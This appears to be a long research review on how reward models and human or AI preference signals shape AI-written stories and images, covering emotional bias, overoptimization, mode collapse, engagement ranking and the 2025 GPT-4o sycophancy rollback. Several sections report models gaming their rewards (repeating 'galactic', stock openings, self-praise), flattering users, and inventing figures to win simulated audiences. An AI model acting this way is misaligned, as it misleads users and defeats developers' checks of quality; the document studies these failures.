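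Part of the weakness may come from disagreement among readers. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, two general readers agreed on about 55% of pairs. We would expect this rate if about 66% of readers preferred the same text in each pair (0.66² + 0.34² ≈ 0.55). Even a perfect predictor of the majority would then match individual readers only about 66% of the time. This is only a rough guide to what was possible, because the texts were different.

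The reward model did worse on other people's judgements of writing. Fein and colleagues tested it on five public datasets, most of which contain machine-written text and edited drafts. It scored between 47% and 54% on four and 67% on the fifth. A model that had learned to recognise good writing in general should have done better, so much of what this one learned seems specific to stories on one forum.

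### Why the benchmark scores can't be ranked

A third benchmark, StoryRMB, relies on language models for most of its labels. Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) built it in *StoryAlign* from 1,133 sets of four stories, with one preferred story in each. Four language models scored the stories for coherence, creativity, characterisation, fluency and relevance, but not for emotion. People checked the resulting rankings, and ranked the stories themselves where the models disagreed strongly.

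GPT-4o did best among existing models, with 66.3%. This score isn't directly comparable with LitBench's 78%, because guessing is right 25% of the time among four stories and 50% of the time between two. Extending the Bradley-Terry model gives a rough conversion. If the preferred story has strength s and the other three have strength 1, a model picks the preferred one with probability s / (s + 3). A result of 66.3% requires s to be about 5.9, so the probability of choosing correctly between two stories would be 5.9 / 6.9, or about 86%.

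GPT-4o may still not understand stories better than the LitBench models do, because the three benchmarks differ in almost everything else:

| Benchmark | Writers | Source of the labels | Guessing | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WritingPreferenceBench | Language models | Trained annotators | 50% | 52.7% for standard reward models, 81.8% for the best model in English |
| LitBench | Reddit users | Reddit voters | 50% | 78% after training on similar votes |
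| StoryRMB | Language models and some people | Language models, checked by people | 25% | 66.3% for the best existing model |

Another difference is that Fein and colleagues' models had learned from votes on the same forum, whereas the models in the other two tests had mostly learned from general conversations with chatbots. On StoryRMB, existing models built specifically as reward models scored between 15% and 50%, and several did worse than guessing. Xia and colleagues found that these models tended to favour machine-written stories over human ones.

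Xia and colleagues then trained their own reward model, which reached 75.0%. They describe its roughly 100,000 training pairs as capturing human preferences, but only about 6,000 are based on how many people had read each story. In about 40,000 others, the preferred text is a human story or a continuation written with help from one, because the researchers assumed these would be better. A language model chose the preferred text in the remaining pairs, which make up more than half of the total. A developer who used this model as a reward would be training partly on another language model's choices, with very little evidence of what readers felt.

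### Enjoyable stories and creative stories

What a reward model learns also depends on the question people answered. WritingPreferenceBench gave its top score to creative work, while someone who upvotes a story may simply have enjoyed it. Sathya, Huang and Cheng presented *Creativity Is Not Enjoyment*, a study that had not been peer reviewed, at a Japanese conference in March 2026. They argue that judgements of creativity depend mainly on novelty, and that enjoyment depends on emotional resonance and how well a story is made.

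Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote 12 short stories for the study in surreal, melancholic, witty or clinical tones. Each of 115 people recruited online read one story and immediately rated its creativity and their enjoyment. They then rated 11 features, which the researchers grouped into four components. Resonance, for example, covered emotional impact, empathy and how far the story made them think. The researchers calculated how strongly each component predicted the two ratings when the others stayed the same:

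| Component | Weight for creativity | Weight for enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| Resonance | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Novelty | 0.31 | −0.03 |
| Style, coherence and engagement | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Following the requested topic and tone | −0.09 | 0.15 |

These numbers support only part of the argument. Novelty was associated with creativity and not with enjoyment, but resonance was the best predictor of both. In a more detailed analysis of the 11 features, emotional impact had a much larger weight for creativity (0.45) than for enjoyment (0.11). The weights for individual features are probably unreliable, since many features overlap and only 115 people took part. Sathya and colleagues also report the weight of fresh vocabulary for enjoyment as 0.09 in one place and −0.11 in another.

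People's ratings of enjoyment and creativity correlated at 0.76. When the two differed, more readers found a story creative but not enjoyable (16) than enjoyable but not creative (4). Training a reward model on enjoyment ratings would do little to make it favour unusual stories of the first kind. But a developer who wants to reward emotional resonance could ask for either rating, at least if people answer as these readers did.

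The melancholic stories had the highest average resonance score, 5.0 out of 7, so general readers can find a sad story emotionally engaging. But as in the research on sad films, the same people reported the feeling and judged the work within a few minutes.

### Pictures in which only the emotion changes

Researchers can test for emotional bias more directly with pictures, because they can change a face and leave almost everything else alone. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes an image reward model trained on about 5 million pairs of votes from a public leaderboard. The model scores overall visual quality, composition and aesthetics, but doesn't explicitly check whether a picture matches the request, so the researchers score that separately. Without that check, the model could score a pleasant face above the frightened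 one someone asked for, because people generally prefer pleasant faces.

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, tested whether this happens. They generated pictures of happy people and edited them to show anger, fear or sadness, trying to keep everything else the same. They then gave each scoring model a prompt describing the negative emotion and checked whether it scored the matching picture higher than the happy one. The proportions of correct choices were:

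| Scoring model | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP (not trained on preferences) | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| HPSv2 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| ImageReward | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| HPSv3 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.44 |

BLIP only measures how well a picture matches a description. Its high scores show that the emotions were visible enough for a fairly small model to recognise. HPSv3, a more recent preference model, chose the happy face about four times in five when the prompt described anger. The other two preference models did better, so the strength of the bias varies between models.

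HPSv3's data collection may partly explain this. According to Guo and colleagues, annotators had to agree with professional artists at least 80% of the time, and the developers trained only on pairs with more than 95% confidence that annotators agreed. This removes careless answers, but also pictures that some people find powerful and others find ugly. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while polished AI pictures often score between 10 and 15.

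Annotators' instructions may also affect how much a reward model favors pleasant images. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that HPSv3 and three other preference models gave higher scores to more attractive faces. ImageReward showed less of this bias, and its annotators' instructions put the least emphasis on personal or aesthetic preference. Developers might therefore reduce the influence of pleasantness by asking annotators which picture better fits the request rather than which one they like more.

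Preference models differ, however, in the kinds of pictures they favour. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) used them to train systems that fill in missing parts of an image. One system trained with HPSv2 produced very bright, vivid and detailed pictures, while PickScore, another preference model, favoured dim lighting and muted colours. A preference for smiling faces in HPSv3 is therefore weak evidence of how PickScore would score them.

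### Generators that return a happier face

A bias in a scoring model affects users only if it changes what a generator produces. Guo and colleagues wrote 30 neutral scene descriptions and inserted "happy", "sad", "fearful" or "angry" into each. They cropped the faces from the generated pictures and used BLIP to score how clearly each face showed the requested emotion.

The most useful comparison is between Flux Dev, a widely used generator, and DanceFlux, a version with further training on a general preference score and a measure of how well pictures match prompts:

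| Requested emotion | Flux Dev | DanceFlux |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Sad | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Fearful | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Angry | 0.51 | 0.27 |

DanceFlux became better at drawing happy faces and worse at the other three, often drawing a neutral or even cheerful person instead. Its developers had trained it with a version of HPSv2, not HPSv3. HPSv2 usually chose the correct face in the editing test, so a scoring model can compare two finished pictures fairly well and still bias a generator towards happiness when used to train it.

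Other generators showed this failure much less. Flux Krea, which its developers aligned to their own team's taste instead of a general standard, scored 0.65 for anger and 0.55 for sadness. Google's Nano Banana scored at least 0.70 for every negative emotion. Training on people's preferences doesn't always remove negative emotions. All these scores came from BLIP rather than human viewers, so they measure whether an expression is recognisable, not whether the picture moves anyone.

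### Emotional information in preference scores

Another experiment suggests that preference models do retain some information about emotion. In *EmoFeedback²*, Shu, Jia and colleagues (2025) trained a generator to produce pictures with a chosen valence and arousal, each on a scale from 1 to 9. A vision-language model estimated the emotion in each picture. The generator earned a reward when the estimate was close to the target. The system could also improve a picture without further training by comparing its best and worst attempts and rewriting the prompt.

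The researchers then replaced the emotion-trained scorer with PickScore, ImageReward or a general vision-language model. A separate program measured how far the resulting pictures were from their targets, so lower numbers are better:

| Method | Valence error | Arousal error |
|---|---|---|
| No reward and no rewritten prompts | 1.118 | 1.356 |
| Rewritten prompts only | 0.683 | 0.904 |
| General vision-language model (Qwen2.5-VL) | 0.806 | 0.891 |
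| ImageReward | 0.635 | 0.872 |
| PickScore | 0.617 | 0.849 |
| Emotion-trained vision-language model | 0.510 | 0.767 |

Shu and colleagues conclude that preference data implicitly teaches a model some emotional cues. The improvement is smaller than it seems from the first row, because most of it comes from rewriting the prompts. If the system rewrote prompts in every later test, as it did with the emotion-trained scorer, PickScore reduced the valence error by only another 0.07, compared with 0.17 for that scorer.

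PickScore's success may also have a simpler explanation. The training prompts described the target emotion in words, and PickScore takes the prompt into account when it scores a picture. It may have rewarded pictures that matched "a gloomy street" without having learned anything about how gloomy streets make people feel. That would still be useful to someone who wanted a gloomy picture, but PickScore would have succeeded by matching pictures to the prompt rather than by recording viewers' emotions.

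### Emotional force or pleasantness

If preference models reward pleasantness, they should score happy pictures higher than sad or angry ones. If they reward strong emotion, whether pleasant or unpleasant, they should treat anger and fear at least as well as sadness, which usually involves less arousal. But Guo and colleagues found that all three preference models made more mistakes with anger and fear than with sadness. Fear was harder to recognise than sadness even for BLIP, but anger was not.

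HPSv3 therefore appears to reward pleasantness, even when someone has asked for the opposite. HPSv2 and ImageReward show the same tendency more weakly. Such models can still help a generator towards a requested emotion, as PickScore and ImageReward did in the EmoFeedback² experiment. But viewers were not asked in any of these tests how strongly a picture affected them, so the results provide no evidence that a higher score means a more moving picture.

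The evidence for stories is less clear. Reddit voters favoured inner reflection and warmth over vivid suffering, but they also favoured wit and penalised sudden hope. A reward model trained on their votes probably learns more than a preference for cheerful stories. Researchers could test this by editing the story about Kai, as Guo and colleagues edited faces. One version could make Mila's grief more intense and another could let her recover by the last page, with the prose as similar as possible. If readers who had asked for a sad story found the first version more moving but the reward model scored the second one higher, the model would have learned to reward comfort over the feeling those readers had asked for.

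## What happens to quality when reactions are optimised

A reaction that tracks quality in existing stories may stop doing so once developers train a model to maximise it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) connects this to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Part of the problem is luck. Suppose the number of readers who cry at a story varies equally with its quality and with chance, such as who happened to read it. If a developer picks a story that scores 2 points above average, its quality will be only about 1 point above average, and the other point will be luck. Gao and colleagues show that ordinary noise of this kind makes the gains in quality smaller but can't make quality fall as the score rises.

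Rewarding a feature that merely accompanies quality, such as length, can produce longer answers that are no better. Quality can fall when training pushes a feature beyond the range found in existing texts. If human stories contain at most two deaths, and those with two are usually the best, a reward model may learn that more deaths are better, with no examples of a story with nine to correct it. Gao and colleagues think that going beyond the range of existing texts explains most of the decline they measured.

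### Craft and provocation

An invented example, which puts numbers on the earlier case of tears and shock, shows how this can happen even when the correlation looks excellent. Suppose training can change a model's stories in two ways. It can improve their craft, q, or add provocation, s, which is shock or anything else that stirs readers however badly the story is written. Training moves the model a distance d from its starting point, and the two changes share that distance:

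q² + s² = d²

Readers' reaction to a story is q + 2s, where q is craft and s is provocation, so provocation affects their reaction twice as much as craft does. The story's true value is q − 0.5s², so a little provocation does almost no harm (s = 0.1 lowers the value by 0.005), but a lot is damaging (s = 1 lowers it by 0.5).

Suppose human writers differ greatly in craft (standard deviation 1) but very little in provocation (standard deviation 0.1). Reaction and value would correlate at about 0.98 among their stories, and a researcher would reasonably conclude that reaction is an excellent proxy for value.

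A model trained to maximise reaction would put twice as much of its movement into provocation as into craft, because provocation earns twice as much. That gives q = d/√5 and s = 2d/√5. Reaction is then about 2.24d, and value is 0.447d − 0.4d²:

| Distance moved (d) | Reaction | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| 0.56 | 1.25 | 0.125 |
| 1.12 | 2.50 | 0 |
| 2.00 | 4.47 | −0.71 |

The stories' value peaks near d = 0.56. Beyond d = 1.12, the stories are worse than they were before training, but more readers cry than at any earlier point, so a developer who measured only crying would see steady progress.

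The result depends heavily on how strongly provocation affects readers. If reaction were q + 0.5s, value would keep rising until d reached about 4.5 and would peak at 2.0 instead of 0.125. But the correlation among human stories would barely change, rising from 0.98 to just under 1, so measuring it more precisely would be a poor way to find out how long it is safe to train.

### How far training can go

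Gao and colleagues found curves of the same shape in real systems. Having people judge outputs at every stage would have been expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised a language model's outputs against the smaller models, and checked the results with the large one.

One way of optimising was to generate n outputs and keep the one with the highest score. The large model's score for these outputs followed the formula

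value = d(α − βd)

where α reflects the early gain and β how quickly further optimisation undoes it. The invented example has the same form, with α = 0.447 and β = 0.4. In the experiments, d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much the optimised outputs differ statistically from the original ones. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results with up to 1,000 outputs per prompt, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000.

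For reinforcement learning, the formula that fitted best was

value = d(α − β log d)

With the second formula, the whole gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, compared with twice the distance for the first. Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the damage. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also describes methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's choices to measure quality.

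In these experiments, Gao and colleagues measured the gap between a small reward model and a large one, but they acknowledge that they didn't measure the gap between the choices people record and what people actually want. That second gap matters more for a reward based on tears. In the invented example, the stories get worse even though the reward is the readers' true reaction, with no prediction error.

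More data helps with the first gap, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the largest achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far the model may move, measured as KL divergence. Whichever of log M and K is smaller sets the limit, so allowing more movement than the data supports brings no further benefit and risks overoptimisation. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6, and its square root by only 40%.

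Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. With their smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the best result and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. They haven't yet tested the formula on human preferences.

### Stories trained on readers' votes

The most direct evidence about fiction comes from the LitBench reward models, which were trained on Reddit upvotes. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues used one of them to train a language model to write stories (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, 2026). They measured quality separately on a creative-writing benchmark, in which another AI model, GLM 5.2, rated 96 stories on 22 criteria.

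The reward rose throughout training, but the benchmark score peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The model also wrote out its reasoning before each story. Mentions of the Reddit forum that supplied the prompts rose from 1% to 59% of cases in this reasoning, even though the reward model did not score it.

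Baldo and colleagues also ran a version in which GLM 5.2 regularly looked for flaws that seemed to raise the reward model's scores. Its list included "circular pseudo-profound dialogue", overlong sentimental epilogues, settings that existed only as metaphors for human emotion, and villains who changed their minds immediately. Several of these are quick ways to make a story seem deep or touching. A second AI model then checked every new story for the listed flaws, and each one it found lowered the story's reward by half a point.

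With these penalties, quality peaked at 62.1 and finished at 60.5, even though the reward model's score ended at about 10.9 instead of 12.2. But GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and scored the results, so some of the improvement may only reflect its preferences. The decline without penalties is harder to explain this way, but both results need confirmation from human readers.

In a parallel experiment on counselling, Baldo and colleagues tried to teach the reward model about known flaws by adding about 15,000 pairs that targeted them and retraining it. Its accuracy on ordinary test pairs stayed at about 78.5%. The counselling model trained against it still got worse after an initial improvement, mostly through different flaws.

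Other teams have reported similar exploits in writing. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) describes a model that adopted stock openings such as "Early morning..." because they reliably earned good scores. It also describes a reward model with a mild bias towards sophisticated-sounding words. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a model trained on a single-number reward appended explanations and praise of its own work. These additions were seven times as long as those from a model trained with the researchers' alternative reward.

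### Phrases that weaken on a second reading

In the 2025 essay "Hydrogen Jukeboxes", the blogger Nostalgebraist described a more literary version of this problem in DeepSeek's R1 and the OpenAI model that wrote about Mila and Kai. According to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, Nostalgebraist complains that such models cram their fiction with "eyeball kicks". Nostalgebraist took this term from the poet Allen Ginsberg and used it for flashy phrases that impress a reader at once.

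In one sample, a woman finds her detached shadow "coiled beneath the kitchen table like a serpent made of smoke". The image is vivid on first reading. On a second, the smoke adds little because a shadow already has no substance, and the serpent suggests a menace that the phrase doesn't explain. The writer Coagulopath noticed that these models keep returning to the same few images, such as echoes, whispers and voids, and joining something abstract to something a reader can touch or see.

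Alexander thinks some of these phrases are good. He defends the OpenAI model's line about "emotions dyed and draped over sentences" as meaningful, and says such lines grate only when they appear every three sentences. Provocation in the invented example is similar, in that a small amount does little harm but the harm grows with the square of the amount.

Alexander explains the style as a set of easy tricks that work on raters with little training. A model can learn a few dozen impressive words and a recipe for combining them much more easily than how to construct a story. This explanation is an inference, because he writes only that both models were "likely" trained with RLHF and doesn't compare either model's fiction before and after that training.

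As a human parallel, he offers a Kenyan writer accused of sounding like ChatGPT, who had learned to write for a school examination that could decide a child's future. Teachers told pupils to open with a proverb and to use "wow words", so characters strode purposefully instead of walking. Examiners' marks evidently produced an ornate style without any reward model. But the example also suggests that ChatGPT could have picked up such a style from the formal prose in its training data.

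Alexander is also unsure how much the fault matters. He doubts that people with refined taste get more pleasure from art than his young daughter gets from her favourite song. As with deathbed scenes, how much it matters may depend on how many such stories someone has read. A preference pair collected from a single reading doesn't record the irritation that builds up over many.

### AI judges and literary nonsense

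Language models that judge writing may reward the same surface features. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, asked OpenAI's models to rate short texts out of 10 for literary quality, according to *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (The Star, 2026). He started with a plain text about a man walking down a rainy street and seeing a surveillance camera. He then added words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon until the text was almost total nonsense.

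One of the most extreme versions, which the models rated highly, included "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum" (the eschaton is the end of the world in theology). Heilig found that versions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 consistently preferred nonsense to the plain text, even with reasoning turned on. Adding nonsense to an argument also changed how they evaluated it. His work has not been peer reviewed. Another complication is that after he published a similar experiment in 2025, GPT began calling some of his phrases a "literary experiment". Heilig suspects that someone at OpenAI had modified GPT to recognise the phrases.

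Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge who was not involved, replied that people may not be very different from AI judges, since almost any intelligence has blind spots. Heilig tested AI judges, not human feeling, so his results don't show whether Shevlin is right. General readers in earlier studies often praised prose for being easy to follow, so they might well reject Heilig's densest sentences but enjoy a milder eyeball kick.

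Heilig worries that the growing use of models to judge other models could pass a preference for nonsense from one version to the next. AI judges had already rewarded strange replies during the training of Echo-N1, and they also supplied the quality scores in Baldo and colleagues' experiment. If GLM 5.2 shares the weakness that Heilig found in GPT, the quality of those stories may have fallen by more than 4 points.

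### Fewer kinds of story

Optimisation can also make a model's stories more alike. *Generative AI mode collapse* argues that this problem persists because it is visible only across a large collection of stories. Preference training often improves the typical output, so a casual user just sees a better story.

Training on preferences can make a model almost always write what only a small majority of readers prefer. Suppose 60 of 100 readers prefer a hopeful ending, 40 prefer a bleak one, and the model initially writes both equally often. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two endings' scores is log(60/40), or about 0.41. In the standard formulation, training multiplies the odds of a hopeful ending by exp(0.41/β), where β is the weight developers put on staying close to the starting model. If β is 1, the model writes hopeful endings 60% of the time. If β is 0.1, the odds become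 about 58 to 1, and the model writes them 98% of the time.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) makes the same point about synonyms. Readers may hardly care which of two words a sentence uses, but a model trained this way can end up almost always choosing the same one.

How much of the loss in real models comes from preferences is less clear. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed two versions of the open model Olmo 3 through each stage of training. They measured variety by comparing the meanings of 16 outputs to the same prompt. The table gives the average change over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the variety in the original model:

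| Version | Supervised examples | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Most of the loss came before any training on preferences, when the models learned to imitate example answers. The Think version lost more at this stage, probably because its examples came from only two other AI models. The later losses aren't clear evidence about human reactions either, since a GPT model made the choices in some of the preference pairs.

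Sixteen stories from the original model amounted to about 6.9 distinct kinds, while 16 from either finished version amounted to about 2.6. Yet an AI judge preferred the finished versions' stories to the original's more than 97% of the time. A third version, which went straight to reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and code, kept nearly all its variety in fiction but won only about half its comparisons, so a developer who looked only at average quality would have no reason to choose it.

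An earlier experiment, cited in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) as 2024 work by Kirk and colleagues, found the opposite order: supervised training preserved variety and RLHF then reduced it. Both results can be right, because the supervised examples differed. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised training does not inherently narrow a model's outputs, and that some models' outputs are more varied than the texts they should resemble.

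### Rival explanations for a shared style

Models from different companies also give similar answers, which needs explaining. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for metaphors about time, 50 times each. In a two-dimensional plot, the answers formed one large group describing time as a river and a smaller one describing it as a weaver. On a broader set of 100 open-ended requests, the average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%.

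Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* A river appeared in 80.5% of answers, but the rest included pickpockets, glaciers, candles and many rarer images. They also found that time was among the least varied of 12 topics. When two answers to the same prompt expressed different ideas, they still scored as similar in 20% to 32% of cases. The original study's pairs scored as similar two to three times as often by the same threshold, so some real similarity seems to remain. But neither team collected human answers for comparison, and many people would presumably choose a river too.

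Training data could account for some of the resemblance between R1 and the OpenAI model. *Generative AI mode collapse* points out that ChatGPT's writing is widespread online and that developers use it to build competing models, which can then imitate its style without any preference training. This does not explain how ChatGPT acquired the style.

Prompts also affect what a model writes. Altman had asked for literary metafiction about AI and grief, so a mournful, self-conscious story was to be expected. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased the measured variety of answers, so a model's range is wider than its usual output suggests. However, prompts can't explain why "galactic" took over the stories in Baldo and colleagues' experiment as training continued, because they tested the model on the same 971 prompts throughout. AI judges can't be the whole explanation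 either, because that reward model had learned from human votes.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers another possible explanation. It argues that a model loses variety because training maximises average reward, regardless of what people prefer. If several endings earn equally high scores, training can still settle on one of them. This could explain why a single theme came to dominate the stories, while the votes would help explain which one. If so, a developer could replace Reddit voters with trained readers and get better stories that were still too similar.

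## Flattery, sensation and manipulation

Overoptimisation can make a story tiresome, but a reader can stop reading it. Rewarding people's reactions might also teach a model to flatter, alarm or mislead them, and they may not notice.

### Moving readers without manipulating them

Trying to move readers isn't a fault in itself, so a definition of manipulation has to depend on how a text gets its effect. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, suggests a way to do this. It considers whether a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values. It doesn't treat a change in behaviour, or deference to an expert, as harmful in itself.

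We can then say that a text manipulates people when it gets a reaction from them by doing one of these things. A charity's appeal can make readers cry with a true account of a famine, but it manipulates them if the charity invents a starving child to raise more money. Nobody has to intend this, since a model can learn to invent details because they earn more reward. Sycophancy also often works through false belief, leaving people with too high an opinion of their own case.

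Sensationalism means exaggerating or selecting material to provoke more excitement, fear or anger than the facts merit. Sentimentality does the same with tenderness and sorrow. A headline that describes a minor product recall as a deadly scandal is sensational, but an accurate report of a massacre isn't, however much it upsets people.

Fiction has more latitude under both definitions. Readers of the story about Kai know he never existed, so his death doesn't deceive them, and people who choose a horror story want to be frightened.

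### What engagement ranking promoted

Social media companies scored posts by people's reactions well before chatbots became popular. Their ranking algorithms decide which posts each person sees, and many favour posts that attract engagement, such as clicks, replies and reactions.

Facebook gave its users five alternatives to the "like" button: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021) reported from internal documents that Facebook's algorithm counted each of these reactions as five likes from 2017. Posts that drew many reactions tended to keep people on the site. The algorithm rewarded posts that provoked strong emotion, whether pleasant or unpleasant, so 20 "angry" reactions counted as much as 100 likes.

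According to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*, a Facebook employee warned that the change could favour controversial posts over agreeable ones and let in more spam, abuse and clickbait.

Critics thought that the newspaper's report exaggerated the role of anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* pointed out that all five new reactions had the same weight. According to Reason (2021), people used "love" about 11 billion times a week and "angry" only 429 million times, so "love" contributed about 26 times as many points in total. But totals don't show which posts gained. If people spread "love" over millions of family photographs and concentrated "angry" on a few thousand political posts, the weighting could still have made those political posts rank much higher. Facebook later reduced the weight of "angry" to zero, according to the Cato Institute.

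These reports describe a formula and the worries about it, but they don't measure its effect. Better evidence comes from Twitter. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the platform's engagement-based ranking with a feed that showed the newest posts first. The algorithm amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users also didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm picked for them, so engagement was a poor proxy even for what they said they wanted.

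Milli and colleagues then explored ranking posts by users' stated preferences. This reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with. Ranking by engagement may therefore err towards sensation, and ranking by stated preferences towards flattery.

### Training a model to win over an audience

A ranking algorithm can only choose among posts that already exist, whereas a language model can write new ones to suit its audience. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when a model learns from an audience's choices. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The instructions in each case were to remain faithful to the source.

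GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 simulated people, who compared two messages about the same product, candidate or article and picked the one that would win their purchase, vote or "like". El and Zou then trained the model on the majority's choice. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments on both messages.

Another language model checked the messages for harmful features. The results for text feedback were:

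| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Feature checked | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Populist language | 26.69% | 29.87% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Populist language | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
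| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

After training, Qwen's social media posts won 7.5 percentage points more often than they would in an even match, and the model's rate of disinformation nearly tripled. Llama's posts also became more popular, but its rate of disinformation fell, so gaining popularity didn't require more disinformation.

The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look more regular than it is. It pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, but the gain came from Llama trained with text feedback, while the disinformation figure came from Qwen trained with the simpler method, which raised Qwen's vote share by only 2.4 points. The abstract's sales figures both come from Llama, but from different training methods.

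"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here, since the check counted only figures that didn't appear in the source. One post about a bombing in the Pakistani city of Quetta gave the death toll as 80, when the article said at least 78. The check would also have counted a correct figure from elsewhere, and it would have missed a false claim without a number.

The increase in invented figures can't explain most of Qwen's success. After training, about 3 more posts in every 100 contained an invented figure. Even if each of those posts went from winning half of its comparisons to winning all of them, Qwen's win rate would rise by only about 1.6 points, compared with the actual rise of 7.5. If the invented figures were largely a by-product, a developer might be able to penalise them without losing much of the posts' appeal.

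El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models still became more popular, but election disinformation no longer rose on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Misrepresentation in sales rose, though three of the four increases were smaller than the variation between repeated checks. The most consistent result was an increase in populist language, such as "take back" or "the system is broken", which occurred for both models, with both training methods and with both audiences. Populist language is the closest of these features to sensationalism, because much of its appeal comes from anger at an enemy.

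El and Zou tested only one result on people. In a survey about 49 products, 38 participants chose between descriptions by the trained and untrained versions of Llama, and preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. This closely matches the simulated result for sales. Misrepresentation had risen by only about 0.3 percentage points, so the survey doesn't show that people fall for false claims. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know enough to penalise made-up information, which the simulated audience had little means of doing.

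### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made things worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

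A useful signal can teach a model to flatter if it has too much weight in the reward. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan. A frank reply scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.8. If thumbs make up 20% of the total reward, the frank reply scores higher overall, 0.80 to 0.64. If they make up 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.68 to 0.60. The model then learns to flatter, even though the primary signal still has more weight and the frank reply still scores higher on it.

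OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its standard evaluations generally gave good results, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In a trial, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and by users' choices between replies, so this trial relied on the same kind of approval that had helped cause the problem.

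Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers' unease was also a kind of emotional response, but it was a better guide than ordinary users' approval because it drew on experience in designing model behaviour and knowledge of the company's written principles, which most users lacked.

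OpenAI presents this explanation as an early assessment. The company changed several things at once and doesn't report an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from that signal.

### High ratings for misleading conversations

Claude's users also tend to approve of conversations that could mislead them. Sharma, who worked at Anthropic, and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs than to rated conversations overall, and the same was true for value judgements and actions.

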